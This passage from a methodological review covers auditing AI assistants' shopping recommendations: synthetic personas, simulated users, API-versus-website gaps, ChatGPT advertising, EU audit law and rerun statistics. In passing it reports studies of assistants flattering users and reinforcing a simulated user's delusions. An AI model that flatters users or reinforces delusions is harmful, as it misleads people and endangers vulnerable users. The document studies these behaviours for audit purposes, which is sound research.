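
where *p*ᵢ is option *i*'s share of all 500 recommendations. Entropy is lowest, ln 5 or about 1.61, when every answer lists the same five options, and highest, ln 500 or about 6.21, when no option ever repeats.

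None of the three measures depends on which options are recommended. Suppose that real users' recommendations divide equally between drills A and B, and the puppets' between drills C and D. Each set of recommendations contains two distinct drills and has an entropy of ln 2, so the puppets match the real users perfectly even though the two groups were recommended entirely different drills. An audit that used these puppets to check whether the maker of drill A gets a fair share of recommendations would report that it gets none.

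A measure of content would compare the shares option by option, for instance

*D* = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|,

with *p* for real users and *q* for puppets. *D* is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the groups have nothing in common, as with the four drills. Two samples of real users would not give exactly 0 either, so an auditor would first split the real users at random and measure the distance between the halves. Puppets cannot reasonably be asked to do better than that. Angelina Wang and colleagues are aware of the gap. They call profiles promising only if their distribution can be aligned with the real one, and they have published their data, so others can attempt the comparison.

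*Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety* (2026) generates shopping queries from personas, then separately scores how varied they are and how closely they follow a set of human-written queries.

### Persona prompts

Most audits of assistants use something close to the profile puppet, because a persona adds only one sentence to the prompt. Such prompts change recommendations. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026), researchers at the company Unusual ran eight shopping prompts with ten personas, 2,000 runs in all. Market leaders largely kept their place across personas, but up to 75% of the recommended set changed among mid-market brands. The researchers compared these shifts with reruns using the same persona, whose sets overlapped by only 0.50 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Monaco and colleagues likewise found that the overlap in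 sources was 0.07 to 0.08 lower between different personas than between reruns with one persona, on the same kind of scale.

Survey research gives little reason to think that the changes resemble those real people would see. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) tested two fairly small models on questions from the World Values Survey, with and without a demographic description. Adding the description did not consistently bring the models' answers closer to those of real American respondents. Most answers hardly changed, and a few changed a lot. The paper recommends always reporting results from the prompt without the description as well. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that personas can amplify stereotypes and that the layout of the prompt alone can produce artefacts.

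Demographic facts reveal little about an individual. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-running conversations, cites an estimate that such facts explain about 1.5% of the variance in how similarly two people respond. In the benchmark's corpus, the demographic fields that a synthetic consumer panel starts from were empty in 156 of 160 cases, while the other persona fields had content three-quarters of the time. A prompt that opens with age, sex and income thus gives an assistant information that real conversations seldom contain and omits most of what they do contain.

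### Simulated users who reply

A shopper who gets a recommendation may object to the price, or mention only on the third attempt that their walls are concrete. To audit such an exchange, researchers need a synthetic user that can continue the conversation, so they use a second language model.

Simulated users are easier to please than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who took the user's part in 165 tasks from a standard test of assistants. The simulated users cooperated too readily, wrote in a uniform style and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity. Assistants consequently succeeded more often with them than with people, and got warmer feedback. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) covers 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks and reports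 a large gap, with the simulators missing some real behaviours and showing others that real users did not. Combining simulators with complementary habits was a first step towards closing it. In a shopping audit, a simulated user who states every requirement at once and accepts the first sensible drill would make the assistant look better at advising than it is, and the audit would miss any brand that tends to come up only after a complaint.

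In *SimInter*, Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues (2026) tried to give simulated users more personality and to detect when that personality became a cliché. They began with 300 people from ReDial, a collection of conversations in which people recommended films to one another. For each person, one model played the user, using that person's film statistics and one real conversation. A second model, which saw neither, interviewed the simulated user for ten turns. A third compared each of the simulated user's answers with the evidence and flagged inventions, contradictions and caricature (stock personalities and made-up reasons).

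The procedure raised 676 flags, 372 of them (55%) for caricature. One simulated user dismissed *The Hangover* and *Superbad* as "loud and obnoxious". The real person had disliked both films but liked similarly broad comedies, so the model had invented the reason. The procedure dropped 196 answers before the interviews fed into the users' profiles. Three of the researchers judged 105 answers without seeing the model's decisions, and their majority agreed with the model on what to remove in 95.2% of cases.

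The enriched users mentioned more varied aspects of films than users built from statistics alone (an entropy of 1.619 against 0.859). But they named a narrower range of films, and those films were, if anything, slightly further from the ones real ReDial users had mentioned. One enriched user used the word "relentless" in three conversations out of four. Shahabi and colleagues leave validation against real users' behaviour to future work. Their checks can show that a simulated user stays within the evidence about a person, but not that the person would have said the same things.

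### Calibrating against real people

The missing evidence has to come from real accounts, either through a field study like that of Angelina Wang and colleagues, which collects outputs, or through data donation, which collects inputs. In data donation, people download their own records from a company and give them to researchers, who can then see what a real history looks like.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected ChatGPT conversations from 300 people, who donated them through a website built for the study. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They had to share their conversations but could choose whether to share other files, such as their ratings of answers. The researchers left out the file with names and phone numbers, but they warn that the chats themselves may identify people. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used the same approach to study what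 ChatGPT stores in its memory about users, which outsiders otherwise cannot see.

Donated records differ a good deal from the material that most puppets use, because the donors had used ChatGPT for months. The 4.8-million-conversation edition of WildChat has about 2.6 million users, with fewer than two conversations each on average. A puppet built from one of those conversations imitates a user with almost no history with the assistant. Heavy users are not typical either, so neither source alone shows what an average account contains.

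Calibration would combine both kinds of data. Auditors would build puppets whose stored details resemble those of donors, put the same recommendation questions to the puppets and a panel of real users in the same week, and compare the shares item by item. They would then adjust the puppets and test them on questions not used in the adjustment. None of these studies has completed this process for an assistant's recommendations. The data also age quickly. The 800-user study covers two models that have since been superseded, and a puppet that reproduced their answers might fail on the current ones. A small standing panel that repeated a few questions every month would show when the puppets no longer matched real users. It would face the same dropout that halved the original sample, and the people who stayed would probably be those most at ease with chatbots.

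## Whether the developer API can stand in for the consumer product

An auditor who has built a synthetic user can send its questions to the developer API or to the consumer website. A script can put "which cordless drill should I buy?" to an API thousands of times overnight, while asking it on chatgpt.com requires an automated browser, which the site may block. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that most work on assistants as product recommenders has used the API. How closely API results match what shoppers see depends on what the company has added between the model and the website.

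### What the website adds

A developer who uses the API decides what instructions, if any, to give the model, whether it may search the web, and how long it reasons before answering. On the website, the company makes these choices and discloses few of them. It also decides which model answers the question. Jennifer Wang and colleagues warn that a platform may serve different versions of a model to different accounts, or for different requests, without telling anyone.

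Routing can depend on what the user asks. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied Health in ChatGPT, a part of the website that has no equivalent in the API. Its models have had extra training on health, and it switches on when ChatGPT detects a personal health question. The researchers selected it by hand for 50 patients' questions, but it activated for only 42, and the other eight all concerned someone else's health. A shopper looking for a knee brace may therefore get one system for their own knee and another for their mother's.

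The two routes may also search differently. OpenAI's API lets a developer state roughly where the user is, and Gemini's does not. On the Gemini website, Jennifer Wang and colleagues could not turn web search off, so they added a line to each question asking the model not to use it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention that content agreements give OpenAI and Google real-time access to Reddit's data, and that a partnership with the publisher Axel Springer makes articles from Politico and Business Insider available in ChatGPT. An auditor cannot assume that such agreements affect answers from the API and the consumer product in the same way.

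The website adds whatever it has stored about the user, but the API has no such information unless the auditor supplies a substitute. ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans may also show an advertisement under the answer.

### Why auditors use the API anyway

Speed is the most obvious reason to use the API. To avoid straining the chatbots' websites, Jennifer Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions in any three hours and stopped for two hours whenever they hit a site's limit. At that pace, asking 100 shopping questions 100 times each would take more than eight days. The researchers cut one set of benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858 to make the work manageable, but collecting the answers still took from 6 March to 24 May 2026, long enough for the products under study to change.

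The API also lets the auditor control the instructions and search settings, as a swap experiment requires, whereas the website does not. Sometimes the API also provides more information than the website. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent shopping questions to OpenAI's API, it listed every page the search had returned, about 37 per question on average, as well as the roughly three that the answer cited. An auditor can use this list to check whether the small drill maker's page came up in the search but was left out of the answer.

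The API offers fixed models, but an auditor may have to choose between a version that stays the same and one meant to resemble the website. OpenAI offers versions with a date in the name, such as the GPT-5.4 version of 5 March 2026, so a second team can later send the same questions to the same version. But the version OpenAI provides for matching the chat product often has a name ending in "latest", and the company can change the model behind that name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues used two such versions, which OpenAI's documentation describes as a way to evaluate the behaviour of the chat models. When they retested one of them two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed.

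### Shopping questions sent both ways

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared the developer API with the consumer product on the kind of question that shoppers ask. They used a language model to find likely requests for buying advice in two public collections of real chatbot conversations, then had people check the results, which left 2,528 questions. From these they selected 117 about physical products that were neither very specific nor tied to a place. The questions had a median length of eight words, and the researchers kept the original spelling.

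They asked each question three times under each of five conditions: the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the two corresponding APIs, and Google Search, where they recorded any AI Overview. They did this in three separate passes, with the questions in a new order each time. Every website session was logged out and used a fresh browser profile and a Dutch IP address. After capturing a website's answer, the script sent the same question to the corresponding API within 0.28 seconds (median 0.17), which left little time for the search results to change between the two. Of 1,755 attempts, 1,536 produced a response.

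The researchers compared the two answers' sources using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of website domains that both answers list divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if each answer lists three domains and they have one in common, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%.

An overlap in sources means little without a comparison, because an assistant rarely lists the same sources when asked the same question twice. Pu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison by putting 50 health questions to GPT-5.4 with web search on.

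| Audit | Website against API | Website against itself | API against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT | 12.0% | 26.0% | 37.9% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, Gemini | 14.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% |
| Pu and colleagues, ChatGPT | 29.8% | 39% (average of both routes) | 39% (average of both routes) |

The first column of figures is lower than the other two in every row. The columns would be close if the website and the API were the same system, so chance variation between answers does not account for the whole difference. In 60.9% of ChatGPT pairs and 43.4% of Gemini pairs, the two shopping answers had no domain in common.

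The kinds of source differed as well. ChatGPT's website more often listed reviewers such as TechRadar and Tom's Guide, while OpenAI's API more often listed manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus. Gemini's API listed user-generated material more often than its website did, with YouTube 44.4 percentage points more likely to appear and Reddit 29.1 points. An auditor who used only the APIs would overstate the influence of manufacturers on ChatGPT's shopping advice and of amateurs on Gemini's.

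The comparison has two limits that matter for the drill maker. The logged-out ChatGPT site's answer about which model it ran on matched the model the researchers used in the API, but they could not verify it, so part of the gap may come from a different model. They also compared the sources cited across the two routes but not the products recommended, and two answers can cite different reviews and still recommend the same drill.

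### Different sources, similar answers?

In several studies, the consumer product and the API differed more in the sources they cited than in the substance of their answers. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, asked ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's API 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety, three times each with and without web search, for a total of 4,812 responses. For each question, they pooled the sources cited in the text of each route's three answers. The two routes shared only 4% of the pages and 7% of the domains, often while choosing the same answer. Because of the pooling, these percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table.

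The substance of the answers agreed much better. With search on, answers from different routes disagreed on 16.3% of comparisons in the bias benchmark, compared with 14.3% for repeated answers from the website. Pu and colleagues similarly found that the medical concepts in GPT-5.4's health advice, such as diagnoses and tests, overlapped by 0.586 across the two routes and 0.619 within a single route.

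API counts may be less accurate for drill brands than for the medical concepts, where they were roughly right even though the footnotes were wrong. A doctor has limited options for a given set of symptoms, and a multiple-choice question has only a handful of answers. But dozens of drills would suit most people, so a change in the reviews that the assistant reads could easily change its choice. None of these studies counted recommended brands through both the API and the consumer product for otherwise identical users.

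An audit of the sources an assistant cites can reach different conclusions through the API than through the consumer website. *ChatGPT as a News Recommender System* (Schatto-Eckrodt, Liebig and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 24,000 answers to questions about news in German-speaking countries, collected over five weeks. According to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, two of Axel Springer's outlets, welt.de and bild.de, supplied about 13% of the references on ChatGPT's website and 2% in the API. Welt.de was the most cited source on the website and the 61st most cited in the API. Public broadcasters made up 34.6% of sources on the website and 12.2% in the API, where encyclopedic sources such as Wikipedia supplied almost 15% of citations.

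An API audit would have found no sign that ChatGPT favours a publisher that has a licensing deal with OpenAI. The website audit found this pattern, but it cannot show that the deal caused it, because Welt and Bild are large outlets that a news search might well return anyway. OpenAI has not explained why the API and website results differ.

### Whether auditors can correct for the gap

If the API differed from the consumer product by a constant amount, auditors could measure the error once and subtract it. Jennifer Wang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on whether the error is constant. They tested seven systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini) on nine benchmarks covering general knowledge and reasoning, social bias, flattery of the user and factual reliability. They sent each question to the website and the API within seconds of each other, in five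 separate trials. They turned memory off, and also turned tools off where the site allowed it.

All seven systems scored higher overall through the API than on the website, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, switching between the API and the website made about as much difference as switching to the neighbouring version, GPT-5.3. The gap varied widely by system and benchmark. The largest was 28.4 points, for one Claude model on the flattery test, and in some cases the website scored higher.

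The order of the systems changed too. For each benchmark, the researchers ranked the seven systems by API score and by website score, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and a value near 0 means unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.52. It was 0.11 on a general-knowledge test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on a test of factual reliability where scores ran from about 12% to 63%. Similarly, an API audit of drill recommendations might identify the dominant brand correctly and still put the mid-sized brands in the wrong order, though the analogy is loose because shopping questions, unlike benchmark questions, don't have correct answers.

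Jennifer Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the website. For five of the systems, they found publicly circulating copies of the hidden instructions and placed them before each question. This made the API's answers less consistent from one trial to the next, close to the website's level of consistency. The average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4, a change well within chance. The copied instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, so the test does not rule out hidden instructions as a cause.

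They also varied how randomly the models chose words and, for some models, how much they reasoned before answering. Changing the randomness did not significantly affect accuracy in any of eight tests. Changing the amount of reasoning did in one of eight, but the 2.2-point difference was too small to explain the wider pattern. The remaining possible explanations are settings that developers can't change through the API and differences between the model versions that companies run in the API and the consumer product.

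In other studies, the gap between the API and the website changed direction when search was switched on or the model version changed. On their safety benchmark, Encarnación and colleagues measured 88.5% accuracy for the API and 85.9% for the website with search off, but 80.6% for the API and 84.4% for the website with search on. Kirgis and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations with a simulated user prone to delusions. With GPT-4o, they found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing the delusion, through the API as on the website, but with GPT-5 the website was slightly worse. Pu and colleagues found the website's answers easier to read than the API's with GPT-5.3 and harder to read with GPT-5.4.

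A correction would therefore need to be specific to a company, a model version, a search setting and a type of question. To estimate it, the auditor would have to collect website answers for that exact combination, and could then audit those answers directly. The auditor can still use the API to enlarge the sample if they first check, on a subset of the questions, that the API and the website produce similar recommendation probabilities, and repeat the check after each update.

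### When the route and the user change together

The 800-user field study compared real accounts on the website with an API that had no user information. Personalisation may not fully explain the difference, because Jennifer Wang and colleagues found differences between the website and the API even with personalisation switched off. Readers naturally attribute the field study's result to personalisation, and Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, describe its answers as differing "due to chatbot personalization".

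Write *Y* for the share of answers that name a given brand. The study measured the left-hand side of

*Y*(website, history) − *Y*(API, no history) = [*Y*(website, history) − *Y*(website, no history)] + [*Y*(website, no history) − *Y*(API, no history)].

The first bracket is the effect of the user's history and the second is the effect of the route. The researchers could not separate the two effects because they did not collect answers from the website for a user without a history.

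For Tesla, the left-hand side was a fall of 58 points, from 93% to 35%. If a new account on the website would have received Tesla in 60% of answers, 33 of those points would come from the route and 25 from the users' histories. If it would have received Tesla in 90%, 3 points would come from the route and 55 from the histories. The published data fit either case.

The logged-out sessions run by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give an estimate of the second bracket, but that estimate is for sources and comes from different questions and later models. The missing condition would have been easy to add, since it only required asking the same 13 questions from empty accounts in the same weeks.

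### Advertising, which the API leaves out

The API gives an auditor a distorted view of the consumer product's sources and wording, and no view of its advertising. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists API users among those who do not receive advertisements, along with subscribers to the more expensive plans.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes how OpenAI chooses advertisements through an auction, in which a bid counts for more if the advertisement suits the conversation. The winner's price depends on the competing bid. The system judges how well an advertisement fits from the advertiser's hints about context, the text of the advertisement and the page it leads to. It may also use the person's past chats and earlier responses to advertisements. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's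 LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns. The advertisement under a drill recommendation may therefore depend on a remark about concrete walls two messages earlier.

To study who receives these advertisements, researchers have to behave like users. For *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 sock-puppet accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. The accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. That is just under three per hundred conversations. Retail and information companies accounted for about 57% of the advertisements, and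 most advertisements promoted the advertiser rather than a particular product.

Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98. If that ratio holds across the range, an extra $50,000 cuts the odds to a little over a third (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The researchers could not explain the pattern. Advertisers might be targeting poorer areas, or the system might assign different commercial value to different audiences. They found no significant relationship with race but considered their sample too small to settle the matter. Three of them have since presented the work to a policy audience in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), which discusses who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost plans.

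Even an audit of the website can miss advertising if it uses a chat mode or account type that shows none. OpenAI does not show advertisements in Temporary Chats, which are kept out of the account's memory. Pu and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues both used that mode to stop one question from affecting the next. Kirgis and colleagues also paid for Plus accounts, and Jennifer Wang and colleagues used Enterprise accounts, neither of which shows advertisements. Those choices were sensible for what they were measuring, but an auditor who copied them to study shopping advice would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT has no advertisements. Asking the assistant would not help, because by default ChatGPT has no access to the advertisements shown to the user.

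Auditors can also observe the website to test the company's promises. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* stated that, during the test, ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. Later figures from a commercial study, reported by Search Engine Land, showed ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts. The two may be compatible, because the promise covered only the test period and the study's "healthcare" category could include vitamins and toothbrushes. An auditor could settle this by reading the prompts.

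It is harder to find out whether advertising changes the recommendations themselves. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities,

P(*x* | do(π), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*),

where *x* is a product, *u* the user's preferences, *c* the conversation and π a commercial intervention such as selling advertisements. The notation "do" means that someone sets the condition deliberately, and ∅ means no intervention. The formula asks how much more likely ChatGPT is to recommend a drill to this user, in this conversation, because of the commercial arrangement.

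Auditors cannot use the API to estimate the second probability, even though it has no advertisements, because it also differs from the website in its instructions, its search and perhaps its model. Any of these differences could change which drill the assistant recommends. OpenAI's free option without advertisements comes closer, but it allows fewer messages a day and removes tools such as image generation.

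The study that Search Engine Land reported offers indirect evidence that advertisements are separate from answers. Only 3.63% of advertisers were also a cited source in the answer above their advertisement, and answers mentioned the advertiser's brand 4.44% of the time. These low rates make crude favouritism unlikely but don't rule out subtle favouritism, because nobody knows how often the same brands would have come up without paying. OpenAI could find out by switching advertising off for a random sample of accounts and comparing the recommendations. Outsiders cannot run that experiment, so the law on access to the company's data is important.

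### What European law will let auditors see

The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the European Union, and OpenAI declared 159.1 million users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to receive this designation, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

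Companies have four months to comply with the strictest duties. PPC Land takes this to mean the end of December 2026, while *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, gives January 2027. Auditors could not yet rely on these duties in early December 2026.

Article 37 of the Act requires an independent audit at least once a year. Unlike external auditors, independent auditors work with the company's cooperation. They can request data, visit premises and question staff, so they could examine the layers that outsiders can only infer. But their task is to judge whether the company has met its duties under the Act. They might check whether OpenAI has assessed the risks to online shoppers without counting how often ChatGPT recommends each brand of drill. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and may remove confidential material from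 the published report.

Under Article 40, a national regulator can vet researchers and require a company to give them data for work on systemic risks in the European Union. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding and be independent of commercial interests, which excludes most firms that sell advice on visibility in chatbots. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request if complying would expose trade secrets or weaken the security of its service, and OpenAI might well do so if asked for its hidden instructions.

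A separate provision of Article 40 covers data that is already publicly accessible on a service, and extends to researchers at non-profit bodies. It suits social networks, where anyone can read a public post, but may be of little use for auditing assistants, because ChatGPT generates its answers in private conversations.

Article 39 should help with advertising because it requires a searchable public archive of advertisements, recording who paid for each one, when it ran, the main criteria for choosing its audience and how many people it reached. Researchers would no longer need 91 accounts to list ChatGPT's advertisers in Europe, but they would still need accounts to learn which advertisement appeared under which answer, since the Act does not require the archive to include the conversation.

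None of these articles expressly requires a way to send test questions through the consumer product at scale. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require an API for researchers that reproduces what consumers get, including features such as connected medical records. For shopping advice, an equivalent API would include the website's instructions, search and advertisements, with a setting for the user's stored history.

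Researchers would have to test a research API before trusting it. Jennifer Wang and colleagues cite work on Meta's and TikTok's research APIs suggesting that the data a platform gives researchers may not match what its users see. Auditors could test for this with the paired design of Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. They would send the same shopping questions to the research API and the public website at almost the same moment, then check whether the API's answers match the website's as closely as the website's own answers match each other when a question is repeated.

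## Repeated answers and the choice of questions

Suppose an auditor has chosen the consumer website and a type of user, and asks ChatGPT which cordless drill to buy. ChatGPT may recommend a Makita in one session and a DeWalt in the next, because each answer is one draw from a distribution of possible answers. The auditor therefore has to ask more than once, and to decide how many times to ask and which questions to use.

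### Scoring a brand over several reruns

Malthouse and colleagues write recommendation probability as BRP@*k*, where *k* is the number of places that count. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR), their other measure, is the average of 1/rank, with zero for an absence. Suppose the small drill maker's brand comes first in one rerun, third in another, and is absent from a third. Then

BRP@5 = 2/3 ≈ 0.67 and MRR = (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.44.

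The choice of *k* matters. BRP@2 for the same brand is only 0.33, because the third place no longer counts.

MRR is harder to interpret alone. A brand that comes second in eight reruns out of nine and is absent from the ninth also scores 0.44, though it appears much more consistently than the drill maker. Falling from first place to second lowers a brand's MRR as much as falling from second place off the list. But MRR can distinguish between brands that have the same BRP@5. When Malthouse and colleagues asked six models for cordless drills, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi all had a BRP@5 of 1. DeWalt had the highest MRR, followed by Milwaukee and Makita, then Bosch and Ryobi.

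### How many reruns

If a brand's true recommendation probability is *p* and the auditor runs the question *n* times in independent sessions, the standard error of the estimate is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a brand's true rate of appearing in answers is 30%, the standard error of the measured rate is 14.5 percentage points with 10 reruns and 4.6 points with 100. An auditor who sees the brand in three of ten answers can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is between about 11% and 60%.

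Reruns can also miss rarely recommended brands. If an assistant recommends a brand at rate *p*, the probability that *n* reruns all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a brand with a 10% rate, that is about 73% for three reruns and 35% for ten, and the auditor needs 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the brand at least once. A small manufacturer that fears ChatGPT never recommends its drills therefore cannot learn much from ten answers that omit them.

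Detecting a change takes even more reruns. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, an auditor needs about 350 reruns before the change and 350 after it. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) proposes a standard protocol for such audits. It also uses an 80% target, and combines simulations with data from five earlier studies to calculate how many reruns that requires.

Schulte and colleagues recommend tracking brands with at least seven runs per question per day, because the standard error in their data fell below 10 points with seven runs. They estimated this by resampling only ten runs of each question. By the formula above, seven independent runs give a standard error below 10 points only for brands that appear in fewer than about 8% of answers or more than about 92%. For the 30% brand, the standard error is 17 points. Seven runs may be enough to identify brands that are nearly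 always present, but they give only a rough estimate for the brands in between.

### How much the answers change

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each shopping question three times, typically about two hours apart, so model updates probably do not explain most of the differences between the answers. The average Jaccard overlap in recommended products was 0.178 for ChatGPT, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.421 for Google's AI Overviews. For two lists of five products, an overlap of 0.178 corresponds to one or two shared products. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products.

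Two ChatGPT answers to the same question were about as different from each other as a ChatGPT answer was from an AI Overview. An auditor who collected one answer from each could easily mistake random variation for a difference between the companies.

The wording also varied. In 27 to 40% of questions, depending on the assistant, the three answers disagreed on whether to call anything "the best". In 21% of questions, ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person in some answers but not others. If a regulator used one screenshot to show that an assistant promotes a product as the best, the next customer might have seen no such claim. The answers disagreed less often, in 11 to 13% of questions, on whether to recommend any product at all.

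The most widely reported figures on how much answers vary between runs come from practitioners. Rand Fishkin of the market-research firm SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai had about 600 volunteers send 12 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, in 2,961 runs. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, ChatGPT and Google's AI each repeated the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* adds that some answers named two or three options and others ten or more.

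The assistants may be less erratic than the 1% figure suggests. If each of 12 brands in a category appeared in 80% of answers, independently of the others, two answers would list exactly the same brands only about 1% of the time (0.68¹² ≈ 0.01), even though every brand's recommendation probability was high and constant. Similarly, Fishkin and O'Donnell found that some brands appeared in 60 to 90% of answers while the rest of the list kept changing. Results were also more stable in small markets than in large ones such as novels.

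The study has other limits. Gumshoe.ai sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, though Fishkin disclosed this and had expected such tracking to be pointless. The volunteers used their own accounts and usual settings, so the variation combines the model's randomness with differences in what each assistant had stored about its user. This is closer to what the public sees, but it cannot show how much one person's answers would change if they asked again.

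Fishkin concluded that a brand's "ranking position" in AI answers is meaningless, whereas Malthouse and colleagues built a measure on it. Their different conditions explain much of the disagreement. Malthouse and colleagues collected lists of at most five brands through the API, and since five drill brands had a BRP@5 of 1, all 240 lists must have contained the same five. When the set is that stable, the order carries information. On a website, the assistant searches, writes paragraphs and can name any number of products. Before reporting a brand's average rank there, an auditor would need to check that it holds steady from one batch of reruns to the next.

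Studies also measure stability in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. *The Dice Roll Method* lists several measures in use, including the coefficient of variation of brand counts, the similarity of whole texts, Shannon entropy and the Gini coefficient. In the example of the 12 brands, the answers would look chaotic if measured by the share of identical lists, but the average overlap between lists would be about two-thirds.

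### When 800 answers count as 145

Rerunning a question reduces uncertainty about that question but helps much less with claims about shopping questions in general, because answers to the same question resemble one another. If ChatGPT recommends a brand for "best drill for concrete" nine times out of ten, a hundred more answers to that question will not show whether it recommends the brand for "cheap drill for a first flat".

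Survey statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which here is the share of the total variation in answers that comes from differences between questions. With *m* reruns of each question, *N* answers are worth only

*N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Monaco and colleagues sent 80 questions ten times each to every engine in each condition, which makes 800 answers. If ρ is 0.5, those answers are worth 800/5.5, or about 145. For a brand with a 30% rate, the standard error is then 3.8 points instead of the 1.6 that 800 independent answers would give.

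A correlation of 0.5 between repeated answers is realistic for at least some features. If *D* is the share of questions on which three repeated answers disagree about a yes-or-no feature, and *p* is how often the feature occurs, then the correlation is ρ = 1 − *D*/(3*p*(1 − *p*)). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found the "best" label in 73% of ChatGPT's answers, 43% of Gemini's and 48% of AI Overviews', and repeated answers disagreed on 27 to 40% of questions. These figures imply a correlation between about 0.3 and 0.65. The correlation for brand mentions may differ, and an auditor can estimate it from a small pilot.

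The table applies the formula to several ways of dividing up the work.

| Questions | Reruns of each | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 145 |
| 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 158 |
| 160 | 5 | 800 | 267 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | 533 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 800 |

Rerunning the same 80 questions ten times as often adds the equivalent of 13 independent answers. The total cannot exceed 160, the number of questions divided by ρ, no matter how many reruns there are.

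New questions cost more than reruns, though, since someone has to find and check them. A standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of reruns per question as √((*c*/*r*) × (1 − ρ)/ρ), where *c* is the cost of adding a question and *r* the cost of one rerun. If a new question costs as much as nine reruns and ρ is 0.5, the auditor should ask each question three times. An auditor who wants to know about one particular question, or whether a rare brand ever appears, needs many more reruns.

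The usual way to account for the clustering is to resample by question. The auditor draws 80 questions at random from the 80 in the audit, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each question drawn, and recalculates the result. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Monaco and colleagues do this within each commercial sector, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also resample questions.

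Resampling individual answers produces intervals that are too narrow. In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) analysed about 37,000 answers to 215 commercial prompts. They report that one model recommended leading brands in 29.4% of the cases where those brands surfaced, with an interval from 28.9% to 29.9%, but they warn that such intervals ignore the clustering of answers by prompt. In a later part of the study, which used 50 prompts, they resampled whole prompts and got appreciably wider intervals. If ρ were 0.5, no number of answers to 215 prompts would be equivalent to more than 430 independent ones.

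Confidence intervals also help with comparisons between items. Sielinski (2026, *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*) asked OpenAI's search product 200 questions about running gear. Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations (interval 5.5 to 12.5%) and Runner's World about 6% (4 to 8%). Because the intervals overlap, Sielinski concludes that the data cannot establish which site leads. Overlap is only a rough test, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. It is safer to calculate the difference within each resampling draw, as Monaco and colleagues do.

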